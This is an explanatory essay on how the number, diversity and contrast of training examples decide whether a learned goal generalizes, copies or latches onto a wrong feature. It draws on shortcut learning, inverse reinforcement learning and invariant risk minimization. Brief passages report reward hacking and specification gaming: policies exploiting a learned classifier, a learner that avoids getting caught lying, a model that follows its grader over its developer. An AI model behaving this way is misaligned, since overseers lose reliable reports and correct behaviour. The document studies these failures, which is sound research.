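# How the number and diversity of examples shape whether a learned goal generalizes or copies

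## What it means to give a learner its goal by example

A learner can be given a goal in two ways: by stating it as a rule, formula or instruction, or by showing examples of it (psychologists often call them exemplars) and leaving the learner to work out what they have in common. A parent uses the second way when teaching the word "dog" by pointing at dogs. Engineers use it to teach machines when they find a goal easier to recognize than to define. They collect pictures of a finished task, demonstrations by a person, answers that people preferred, or past attempts that earned a reward. Any set of examples fits more than one goal, and the number and variety of the examples help determine which goal the learner picks up.

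Take a household robot. Its owner wants it to put a cup on a tray, and gives it ten photographs of the finished job. All ten show the same white cup on the same red tray, on the same kitchen counter, from the same camera. The owner means "the cup is on the tray". But the photographs fit other goals equally well:

- the cup is near something red
- the cup looks the way it looks from that camera angle
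- the image matches one of these ten, pixel for pixel

A person looking through the photographs hardly notices the other goals, because people already know what trays are for. The robot may not.

### Three outcomes

"The cup is on the tray" is the intended invariant, the feature that the person giving the examples wants the learner to pursue wherever it appears. The red near the cup, the counter and the camera angle are surface features, which are in the examples but aren't part of the goal. A learner is copying if it treats only what closely resembles its examples as the goal. It may also settle on a wrong shared feature, such as the red, that all the examples have in common but nobody intended.

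A robot that has settled on red does generalize. It will pursue its goal in kitchens it has never seen, with trays, towels and tablecloths, as long as they are red. So the news that a system "generalized" leaves open what it generalized, and a trial in twenty new kitchens, each with a red tray, would turn up nothing wrong. Other scenes do separate the three robots:

| What the robot learned | Red tray, same kitchen | Blue tray, new kitchen | Red cloth, new kitchen, no tray |
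|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on tray (intended invariant) | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Cup near something red (wrong shared feature) | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Scenes much like the ten photographs (copying) | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The blue tray alone would not show whether a robot is copying its examples or seeking red, since the robot would reject it either way. Real learners also fall between these two cases. A robot might accept red trays in any kitchen, but only when it sees them from the camera height used in its examples.

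Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave a similar account of what neural networks learn and illustrated it with a small experiment. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions. The training pictures gave the network no reason to use shape rather than position, or even rather than the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

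The training distribution is the range of situations that the training examples come from and how often each occurs. A network that has memorized its training pictures will do badly on new pictures from the same distribution, but a network that relies on position will do well, because position still gives the right answer. Researchers need an out-of-distribution test to expose the second network, using situations that differ systematically from training. Geirhos and colleagues call the memorized rule overfitting, which corresponds to copying, and the position rule a shortcut, which corresponds to a wrong shared feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. This is surely in part because the word "shortcut" depends on what somebody intended, and Geirhos and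 colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

The network learned position, although shape fitted just as well, because of its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the examples equally well. This bias comes from the network's design, the training method and anything the network learned earlier. The star-and-moon network had separate connections for every pixel. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

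A learner's bias can even outweigh the evidence in its examples. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, and reports that deep networks tend to rely too heavily on features that are easy to extract but less reliable. A patch of red is easier to extract than "on", which is a relation between two objects. However, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to guide agents' choices more than color did. They trained the agents to reach an object of one shape and one color in a maze, then offered them a choice between two objects. Two robots with different biases could therefore learn different goals from the same ten photographs, one about trays and the other about red.

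### From photographs to behavior

Besides recognizing a finished task, the robot has to learn how to complete it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It receives a reward, which is a number for how an attempt turns out. Training adjusts the system's policy, the rule that turns what it observes into actions, to increase that reward. Engineers can use ten photographs to train a success classifier, a network that scores how likely a camera image is to show the finished task, and use the score as the reward.

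This setup has two learners, one after the other, and either can go wrong. If the classifier has learned to respond to red, the policy will competently learn to bring cups to red things. If the classifier is right but the tray always stood at the left end of the counter during practice, the policy may learn to carry cups to the left. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralization, which means the learner competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The usual example is a game agent that ran to the right end of the level, where a coin had always been, instead of seeking the coin. *Reward Function Design*, a starter guide for people who write reward functions, distinguishes this from specification gaming, in which the reward function itself rewards the wrong thing. It also gives an example without images, in which the learner can't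 tell a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying.

### Number, repetition, diversity and contrast

Advice to "give it more examples" can mean several things. Suppose the owner takes ninety more photographs of the same cup on the same tray. This raises the number of distinct examples from ten to a hundred. Small changes in the light and the cup's position make it harder for the network to succeed by matching single pictures, but every photograph still has red in it. Training on the original ten photographs ten times over also presents the network with a hundred pictures, but this repetition adds only more chances to memorize and no evidence about the goal.

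Now suppose the owner still uses ten photographs, but of ten trays in different colors, taken in different kitchens and from different heights. The number of examples is the same, but they are more diverse, meaning they differ more in features that are not part of the goal. The trays are no longer all red, so the learner can rule out red as a candidate. One blue tray would have been enough, because it is a disambiguating example, one on which two candidate goals disagree, so that seeing it rules one out. Diversity only helps rule out features that vary, so photographs of a red tray in ten kitchens and from ten heights would still leave red as a candidate.

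There is also a kind of wrong goal that no amount of diversity removes. "There is a cup in the picture" fits every photograph of a cup on a tray, whatever the colors and the kitchens, and so does "the cup is near a tray". Any goal broader than the intended one survives all the true examples. What removes it is contrast with non-examples: pictures that the owner labels as failures, such as a cup standing beside the tray. The most informative are near misses, which differ from a success in a single respect. (A learner can also discount broad goals by reasoning about how somebody chose the examples, but for that it needs a sampling assumption, a supposition about how the choosing went.)

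Studies have often failed to distinguish between these things. Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, reviewed work from many fields and repeatedly found that more variable practice makes learning harder at first but leads to more general skill later. But "variability" there covers at least four things, including the number of different examples and the schedule of practice. Raviv says in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The role of variability* (2022) that nobody had compared them directly. The effect can also depend on which feature varies. *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning* describes a small experiment in which people practiced a visual skill. Varying the phase of the pattern (roughly, where its light and dark bands fall) helped them transfer the skill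 to new locations, but varying its contrast did not.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compares the number of examples with their diversity fairly directly. It reports on robot policies that learned from demonstrations in varying numbers of settings, each with its own object. Performance in new settings with new objects rose steadily with the number of settings, following a power law. Within each setting, a quarter of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them. A larger dataset is not enough on its own for learning from images either. Geirhos and colleagues observe that opportunities for shortcuts remain when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because even large and varied datasets contain systematic biases.

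An experiment similar to the cup and tray example shows the value of contrast. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a robot arm 80 pictures of a mug on a coaster and had it learn to push the mug there. They compared four ways of getting a reward from the pictures. The arm never succeeded in ten trials when the reward came from a classifier trained once, before practice began. Policies are known to exploit such classifiers by finding scenes unlike any in the training set that still score as success. Using the robot's own attempts as non-examples also gave a 0% success rate. Asking a person 25 yes-or-no questions, each about the scene that the classifier currently rated highest, gave 60%. Combining the two methods gave 100%.

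The percentages are imprecise because they come from ten trials on one robot. The questions also provided more than contrast, since a "yes" from the person added a new success picture. Still, the pre-trained classifier also scored zero on the two other tasks, draping a cloth and shelving a book, while the combined method scored 100% on both. In the book task, the success pictures showed books in different slots, and the robot learned to use whichever slot was nearer, whereas a single target picture would have sent it to the same slot every time.

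### How the question reached alignment research

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The question of giving goals by example entered the field in 2001, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that machines could learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers could then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that photographs of smiling people fit both the category "smile" and a category that includes microscopic smiley faces. The category the machine adopts depends on how it generalizes from the photographs, but the correct one depends on what people want, which the photographs do not contain.

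Critics have since responded that language models handle such categories well. For example, a current model will answer "no" if asked whether tiny molecular smileys would do. Defenders reply that a model can correctly predict what people would approve of without pursuing it. The critics have a point about inductive bias, since a learner that already has the concept of a tray can get much more from ten photographs. But the smiley example does not show what goal such a learner would take from the photographs.

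Eight years later, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) turned this worry into a research problem called inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They retell a story in which the US Army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but the network learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story exists in several versions and may never have happened. They also describe a case from the laboratory of machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, where a classifier identified bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day of preparation.

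Taylor and colleagues wanted a learner that would notice it had seen no Soviet tank under clouds, and ask the user. One picture of an American tank in sunshine, labeled by the user, is enough to rule out sorting by brightness. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) makes the same point with a classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs. Given a wild cat, the classifier should answer "This is ambiguous". The problem also arises with goals that can't be photographed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that when people train a system to answer honestly, even feedback that is always correct also fits the goal of giving answers that human judges would accept.

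### Telling copying from generalizing

To tell the outcomes apart, researchers need a case where they would lead to different answers, and such cases are easier to build in some kinds of research than in others. A theorist can list the possible goals and work out which ones fit a set of examples. This shows what an ideal learner could conclude, but little about what a particular network will do. Psychologists show people new items, some that resemble the examples on the surface and some that share only the rule, and record which ones they accept. But people bring a lifetime of knowledge that experimenters can't control. Researchers have much more control over small networks because they know everything such a network has seen. They can calculate how a pure memorizer and a learner of the general rule would each answer a new problem, then see which answer the network comes closer to.

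A blunter test of a learned reward is to train a policy to maximize it and check whether real success rises with the score, as in the mug experiment. For game agents, researchers move the object the agent should pursue away from its usual place. For language models, experimenters can change the labels or the wording of examples in a prompt, or train a model further on narrow examples of conduct and then ask it about something unrelated. These results are harder to interpret because a large model's earlier training is too vast for anyone to survey, so a good answer may come as much from that training as from the examples.

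One recent design avoids part of this problem by setting two goals against each other. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the model's grader rewards a certain feature and that its developer wants the opposite. For the other copy, the documents swapped the grader's and developer's preferences. Both copies then did the same tasks, and the difference in how often the feature appeared measured how far the model was following its grader.

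## What a set of examples can determine in theory

Theorists often study an ideal learner that checks every goal it considers possible against every example. If this learner cannot tell two goals apart, a real learner with the same examples can only guess between them, although its inductive bias may help it guess well.

### Ruling goals out

The ideal learner starts with its list of candidate goals and deletes any that give the wrong answer on an example. Computer scientists call the remaining candidates the version space. If two candidates agree on every example so far, either both remain or both have been deleted, and a million more examples of the same kind won't change that. Only a disambiguating example can separate them, as the blue tray separated "on the tray" from "near something red".

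An example is therefore more useful the more candidates it removes. If a learner starts with 1,000 candidates and each question splits the remaining ones evenly, ten answers are enough to leave a single candidate, because 2^10 is 1,024. But a thousand photographs of the red tray could leave hundreds of candidates.

Ruling out the goals that conflict with the examples doesn't rank the ones that remain. To rank them, the learner needs a prior, which assigns each goal a number for how plausible it was before the learner saw any examples. The prior is the ideal learner's form of inductive bias. An assumption about how the examples were sampled can also help, because it can make some of the remaining goals better explanations of the examples than others.

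### The size principle

For example, a set of 100 animal pictures might have 20 of dogs, including 5 of Dalmatians. A person has a category in mind, and the learner gives equal priors to three possibilities: Dalmatians, dogs and animals. The person draws a picture at random from the category, and it shows a Dalmatian.

All three categories contain the picture, but they don't explain it equally well. The chance of drawing that particular picture is 1 in 5 if the category is Dalmatians, 1 in 20 if it is dogs and 1 in 100 if it is animals. In general, if |h| is the number of things in category h, the likelihood of n independent random draws from it is

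(1/|h|)^n

as long as h contains all of them, and zero otherwise. Psychologists call the resulting preference for smaller categories the size principle.

Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into probabilities by multiplying each by its prior and dividing by the total. The priors are equal here, so they cancel. With one Dalmatian, the likelihoods are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01, which add up to 0.26, so the probabilities are 0.77 for Dalmatians, 0.19 for dogs and 0.04 for animals. With three Dalmatians, each likelihood is cubed, and the probability for Dalmatians rises to 0.98. If the three pictures show three different breeds, the probability is zero for Dalmatians and 0.99 for dogs.

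To decide whether a new picture belongs, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the categories that contain it. The probability that a poodle belongs falls from 23% after one Dalmatian to less than 2% after three. The extra examples make the learner generalize less because three Dalmatians in a row would be unlikely if the category were all dogs.

The household robot's owner could run into the same trouble. Suppose one in ten scenes with a cup on a tray has a red tray. If the robot treats its ten photographs of the red tray as random draws, they multiply the odds of "cup on a red tray" over "cup on a tray" by ten billion. Ninety more photographs of the red tray would make the robot even more confident that the goal requires a red tray.

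Number and diversity also interact when a feature varies by degrees. Suppose the photographs come from camera heights that span 20 centimeters, and compare the narrowest range of heights that fits them with a range 20 centimeters wider. Each photograph halves the likelihood of the wider range relative to the narrower one, so after ten photographs its likelihood is about 1,000 times lower. If the ten heights had spanned a meter, the likelihood of a range 20 centimeters wider would be only about 6 times lower.

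Taken alone, the size principle would lead straight to copying. The smallest category that contains three pictures of different dogs is the list of those three pictures, and it beats "dogs" by about 300 to 1 if the learner considers both equally plausible beforehand. What prevents this is the prior. There are 161,700 ways to choose three pictures from a hundred, so a learner that gives all these lists together the same weight as "dogs" can give each of them very little. "Dogs" then wins by about 550 to 1. After a single picture, the same calculation favors "dogs" over the one-picture list by only 5 to 1. So for a learner that prefers rules to arbitrary lists, more distinct examples do count against copying, even while they can tighten its grip on a wrong shared feature. (Later experiments on small neural networks look for a similar trade-off, between fitting the data and keeping the solution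 simple.)

### When the examples are not random draws

All of this assumes that the examples are random draws from the goal category. Suppose instead that the person picks pictures without regard to the category and then truthfully says whether each one belongs. The chance of picking a Dalmatian is then the same whatever the category is, so every category that fits the examples gets a likelihood of 1, and the size principle no longer applies.

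| Pictures, all in the category | Random draws from the category (Dalmatians / dogs / animals) | Picked up first, labeled afterwards (Dalmatians / dogs / animals) |
|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 0.77 / 0.19 / 0.04 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |
| Three Dalmatians | 0.98 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |
| Three different breeds | 0.00 / 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.50 / 0.50 |

Under the second assumption, the number of Dalmatian examples makes no difference. Examples of different breeds still rule out the category "Dalmatians", but "dogs" and "animals" remain equally likely until the person labels a cat.

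A learner can also mix the two assumptions. If the learner supposes that only one picture in ten was deliberately drawn from the category and the rest came from the whole set of 100, three Dalmatians still give the Dalmatian category a probability of 0.87, so a small share of deliberate draws restores most of the effect. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when told explicitly about random draws, but not consistently.

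Neither assumption fits the robot owner's case well. The ten photographs come from one session in one kitchen, so the tray was chosen only once. A learner that accounted for this would count the tray as one draw, and its odds in favor of "red tray" would rise tenfold instead of ten-billionfold. An ordinary image classifier learns only to predict a label from a picture and ignores how the pictures were chosen. It is therefore closer to the right-hand column, where any narrowing has to come from the learner's inductive bias.

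### What behavior reveals about a reward

A system can also learn a goal from examples of behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning, it watches an expert act and tries to infer the reward the expert is pursuing. It needs the reward, and not just a copy of the behavior, to do the right thing where the expert's habits no longer work.

Any behavior fits many reward functions, including one that is the same everywhere, which no amount of observation can rule out. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separated the harmless reasons for this ambiguity from the harmful one. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change what an agent should do in any environment, so it doesn't matter that behavior can't reveal these differences. The ambiguity is harmful when two reward functions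 lead to the same behavior in the observed environment but different behavior in another.

They illustrated this with an agent in a grid of squares with walls. From every starting point, the agent takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y a little and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Watching the agent for longer in this grid can't show which is true, but moving the walls can. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, it goes to y and stays there when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which gives an idea of how much more it values x.

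An observer who can build any environment needs only a few to determine the whole reward. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst states by giving the agent direct choices between pairs of states and keeping the winners (or the losers) for the next round. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying put and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. If it takes the gamble, the observer worsens the odds in the next environment, and if it stays, the observer improves them. One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, about twenty environments are enough.

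Nobody has that much control over the world, so Amin and Singh also considered an observer who can only choose from a fixed set of environments. The observer picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining candidate rewards, watches the behavior there, and picks again. In their simulated ten-by-ten mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth 0. Even the best of many attempts to infer these rewards from a single maze got at least one square wrong by more than 5.

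Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much a single environment leaves open. They considered agents that favor better actions but give every action some chance, and they let the observer know the agent's policy perfectly, as if after unlimited observation. They proved that a reward f fits the policy π if it has the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

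where s is the present state, a the action, λ the strength of the agent's taste for randomness, γ the weight it gives to the next step relative to this one, and T(s′|s, a) the chance of landing in state s′, with the sum running over all s′. The function v gives the total reward, including a bonus for randomness, that the agent expects from each state onward. The observer can fill in any v whatsoever and get a reward that explains the behavior perfectly.

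Counting gives the same result. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy provides only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each state. The observer cannot tell whether the agent goes through a door because it likes doing so or because of what lies behind it.

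A second environment can remove this freedom, because a different place may lie behind the door. Cao and colleagues proved that two agents with the same reward, but different environments or degrees of patience, reveal the reward up to a constant, provided that the two situations differ enough. Their condition for "enough" was hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent condition that a computer can test. For two experts and S states, the observer has a set of linear equations in 2S unknowns, the two experts' values for each state. The reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the matrix of those equations has rank 2S − 1, which means that the equations contain 2S − 1 independent constraints and leave only the harmless constant undetermined.

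Two experts are therefore not always enough to identify the reward, and sometimes no number of experts is. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment with a variable that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, such as the weather or a stock market. People's actions can't show how much they like sunshine for its own sake if they can't affect the weather. This gap is harmless as long as the learner can't affect the weather either. It would matter if a learner using the inferred reward later gained control of something the experts could never influence.

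Rolland and colleagues then gave conditions under which two experts' behavior is enough to train an optimal agent for one particular new environment, even if it doesn't determine the whole reward. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few chosen features also makes it easier to identify, but this assumes that those features are the ones that matter.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person acts in the same environment as the machine and can try to clear up its uncertainty about the goal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the ambiguity remains even with this interaction if there is only one environment, and proposes using several tasks to resolve it.

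### Goal-environment ambiguity

Engineers who write the reward themselves face the same problem in the form of goal misgeneralization. Friedl and colleagues define the ambiguity behind it as follows. Let U be the training objective, Ũ another goal, and S the set of situations (strictly, distributions over situations) that training covers. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if the two goals have the same set of optimal policies for every member of S. A perfect agent for one goal is then also perfect for the other, and no score earned in training can distinguish them.

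Ambiguity between U and Ũ is harmful when, in some new situation, every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U. Friedl and colleagues prove that if such a Ũ exists, and if the training method may produce any agent that is capable in the training situations, then it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal outside them. This result depends heavily on the second condition. The proof shows that the wrong goal is possible but doesn't give its probability, and a training method with a helpful inductive bias might seldom produce it. Avoiding the wrong goal would then depend on that bias, because the examples can't distinguish the two goals.

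Their example is an agent that learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels, which are all correct because the code is simple enough for the engineer to check. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" lead to different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is the code people would most want the agent's help with.

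Examples that distinguish the two goals can make matters worse. Suppose the engineer does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that an agent can learn. The two goals then disagree on some training examples, and the labels on those examples match the engineer's conclusion. Friedl and colleagues prove that every sufficiently capable agent then learns to predict the engineer, so more examples of this kind would only confirm the wrong goal.

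### Features that vary between environments

So far, an example has either fitted a goal or ruled it out. In real data, a surface feature is often only loosely linked to the right answer. Most cows stand on grass, for example, but some stand on beaches. A cow on a beach doesn't rule out grass as a clue, because grass still points to the right answer most of the time. The learner needs some other sign that it shouldn't rely on grass.

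*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking whether the link between a feature and the label stays the same across environments. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. Pasture is a strong clue in both countries, but its strength varies, while the features that make an animal a cow stay the same. Ordinary training pools the photographs and loses this information. Splitting the pool randomly in two would not recover it, because both halves would have about the same mix of backgrounds.

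A small calculation from their paper shows the idea at work. A quantity X₁ causes Y, and Y in turn causes X₂. Each step adds random noise:

- X₁ is noise with variance σ²
- Y is X₁ plus noise with variance σ²
- X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y in two environments, one where σ² is 10 and one where it is 20. The best linear prediction from both quantities gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. It relies almost entirely on X₂ because X₂ follows Y more closely than X₁ does, but the weights change between environments. If the learner uses X₁ alone, the best weight is exactly 1 in both. This rule is less accurate in training, but it still works if somebody sets X₂ to a million, which would make the rule that uses both quantities fail.

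Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns this into a training objective. The learner looks for a representation of the data (a choice or combination of features) for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. Among the representations that qualify, it chooses the one with the lowest total error.

How many environments does this need? Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharp threshold for the linear case. They divide the features behind each observation into invariant ones, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental ones, whose relation to the label can change from one environment to the next. (They avoid the usual word "spurious" for the second kind, since the label may really cause such features.) Their assumptions are these:

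- The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment.
- Given the label, the invariant features follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every direction, the same in all environments. The environmental features follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², and both μ_e and σ_e² can differ between environments.
- The observation is a linear function of all these features, and no two sets of feature values produce the same observation.
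- The learner knows which environment each example came from, and has unlimited examples from each.
- The learner uses a linear representation, meets the IRM condition exactly, and ends up with a classifier that is not simply zero.
- The environments are not degenerate. Whenever the mean of one is a weighted sum of the means of the others, with weights αᵢ, the weights do not add up to 1. In addition, the ratio (σ_e² − Σαᵢσᵢ²)/(1 − Σαᵢ) differs for at least two environments. Values picked at random from a continuous distribution meet both conditions with probability 1.

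Let E be the number of training environments and d the number of environmental dimensions. If E is greater than d, the learner uses only invariant features, and its rule holds in every possible environment. If E is at most d, the environments' means need only be linearly independent, which replaces the last condition on the list. Some representation then uses environmental features, still passes the invariance test, and has a lower error than the correct representation, so IRM will select it instead.

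This happens because the learner can combine environmental features. Each feature's relationship to the label changes between environments, but a suitable weighted sum of the features can be related to the label in such a way that the same classifier is optimal for it in every environment the learner has seen. Finding that sum means solving one equation per environment, with one unknown weight per dimension, which is possible as long as there are no more equations than unknowns. The sum is then a wrong feature that the seen environments share, and designers are unlikely to think of checking for it.

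Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 3 invariant and 6 environmental dimensions. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using only the invariant features, and 99.8% using the environmental ones as long as conditions stayed the same. The researchers then reversed the link between the environmental features and the label. With fewer than 6 training environments, IRM failed about as badly as ordinary training. With 7 or more, it came close to the ideal rule, and occasionally it did so with 6. But training was unstable, and the researchers had to tune its settings carefully to keep IRM from reaching the same solution as ordinary training.

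Photographs could easily have thousands of environmental dimensions, and few datasets come divided into thousands of labeled environments. Arjovsky and colleagues are more hopeful. Their guarantee also requires more environments as the problem grows, but they report that two were often enough in their experiments. The threshold applies to what the objective guarantees in the worst case, and particular problems can need fewer environments.

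Without the assumption of linearity, the guarantee no longer holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the ideal rule on all but a tiny fraction of the training data and nearly meets the practical version of the IRM condition, but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor in any environment far enough from the training environments. The objective therefore can't exclude such a predictor, though training might not find it. A learner can avoid this failure only if its training environments roughly cover the range it will meet later, and in that case ordinary training would probably do as well.

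The number of environments here is very different from the twenty or so that settled a reward over 100 states. The two problems aren't directly comparable, but the numbers differ partly because Amin and Singh's observer designs each environment to halve the uncertainty about every state. When a learner can't choose its environments, each one removes about one degree of freedom.

### Asking where the candidates disagree

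If designed examples are so much more informative than found ones, a learner should help choose them. In inductive ambiguity identification, the learner does this by asking a person about a situation where the goals that still fit the examples imply different answers.

The main practical difficulty is finding rival goals, because ordinary training produces only one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a method that first trains several predictors that all fit the labeled examples but disagree as much as possible on unlabeled data from the new setting. It then uses a few labels from that setting to choose among them. For the cup and the tray, the owner would supply unlabeled photographs of other kitchens, then label a few on which the predictors disagree. The method did much better than earlier ones on data that left the intended feature badly underdetermined. But it needs data from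 the new setting, so somebody must know in advance what that setting will be.

Researchers who train robots from human preferences ask questions in a similar way. *Learning Objectives and Preferences*, a set of slides, models the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars. The robot shows a person two ways of doing a task and asks which is better. Each question corresponds to a plane through the space of possible weights, and the answer indicates which side is more likely to contain the true weights. A good question removes a large part of the space whichever way the person answers. In one shelf-stocking task, a robot learned the person's preferences from ten well-chosen questions, but after ten random questions it still had not properly learned to avoid dropping things.

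Nobody can draw such planes for neural network rewards, so researchers train several networks and look for behavior that the networks score differently. They restrict the search to situations that a learned model of the world rates as plausible, since the networks can give very different scores to situations that will never occur.

All these methods assume that the true goal, or something close to it, is among the candidates. Suppose the person's category in the 100 animal pictures is really "pets", and the examples are a Dalmatian, a poodle and a cat. The poodle rules out "Dalmatians" and the cat rules out "dogs", so the learner gives "animals", the only candidate left, a probability of 1. With no other candidate to disagree, the learner has no reason to ask about a crocodile and will accept it. If somebody labelled the crocodile as a non-example anyway, no candidate would remain, and the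 learner would find out that its list was wrong. A learner that allows for mistaken answers might not find out even then, because it could treat the label as an error and keep the least bad candidate.

Adding more candidates helps only up to a point. Suppose the learner treats every possible set of the 100 pictures as a candidate category and gives them all equal weight. After any number of examples, exactly half of the sets that fit those examples contain any given new picture. The learner then has to ask about every picture it hasn't seen, and without asking it can only repeat the answers it already has. Its list of candidates has to be short enough for it to generalize but must still include what the person wants.

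The slides include a case in which the list of candidate rewards was too short because it left out mixtures of rewards. A simulated car learned to turn left across oncoming traffic from the preferences of its users. From a timid driver it learned to stop and wait, and from an aggressive one to turn ahead of the other car, and in neither case did it crash. When it learned from both drivers together, it collided with the other car, because the method fit a single reward to answers that did not come from one. The researchers added mixtures of several rewards to the candidates. They also asked people to rank several options instead of choosing between two, because no number of choices between two options can reveal such a mixture.

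## Experiments on how people learn categories

An ideal learner works through a list of candidate categories, but nobody knows which candidates a real person considers. To avoid this problem, psychologists invent categories that people could not have seen before. They show people some of the members and then record how they sort new items.

### Dot patterns around an unseen prototype

Michael Posner and Steven Keele published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1968. An experimenter places nine dots at random to make a prototype, the pattern at the center of a category, then shifts the dots at random to make a distortion, another member of the category. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, a later brain-scanning study, describes the usual procedure. The dots start inside the central 30 by 30 squares of a 50 by 50 grid. Each dot then either stays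 in place or moves within a 20 by 20 area around it, and higher distortion levels make longer moves more likely.

People train on distorted versions of several prototypes, without seeing the prototypes. They guess which category each pattern belongs to, and the experimenter tells them whether they were right. One group may train on low distortions, which look much alike, and another on high distortions, which vary more. Both groups then sort patterns from training, new distortions and the prototypes, without feedback.

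People here are meant to learn the arrangement of dots that the members of a category share, and the random shifts are surface features. People who had only copied the examples would do well on the old patterns and poorly on new ones.

In a classic experiment on classifying patterns, people classified the unseen prototype more easily than control patterns from the same category, according to the original abstract (reprinted by Psychology Software Tools with a computer version of the experiment). Those who had trained on more variable patterns were also better at classifying highly distorted new ones. Diamond's *On the acquisition of pattern encoding skills* summarizes the classic results, reporting that people classified the prototype as reliably as the patterns they had trained on. They did less well on new distortions, and worse the more distorted these were.

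Posner and Keele took this as evidence that people abstract the prototype from the examples. But their result on variability is hard to interpret, because three of the four prototypes were familiar shapes (a triangle, an M and an F) and only the low-variability group recognized them.

The prototype's advantage may also come partly from how prototypes look. *False prototype enhancement effects in dot pattern categorization* reports two experiments in which researchers told people they were being shown patterns too briefly to see, but showed them none. The participants still rated prototypes as more likely than distortions to belong to the category, even though they had no examples from which to abstract a prototype.

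### More examples, or more practice?

Donald Homa and colleagues varied the number of examples in each category and repeatedly found that people abstracted the prototype more easily from larger categories. Goldman and Homa found the same in *Integrative and metric properties of abstracted information*, and also looked at whether people abstract a feature's average or its most common value. If four members of a category have noses 2, 2, 2 and 6 centimeters long, a learner who averages will expect a nose of 3 centimeters, which none of them has, while a learner who uses the most common value will expect 2. People mostly seemed to use the most common value. They averaged only when the members varied little and the categories were hard to tell apart.

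Learners can also get more practice with a larger category. If every pattern appears once per round, a category of nine patterns gets three times as many trials as a category of three. Hu and Nosofsky (2022), in *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat*, compared training on many patterns with repeated training on a few, keeping the total number of trials equal. *Combined Experiments* (Gorman, 2024) lists the design and results. All 89 students had 225 training trials with three categories. One group saw 5 patterns per category, 15 times each, and the other saw 75 patterns per category, once each.

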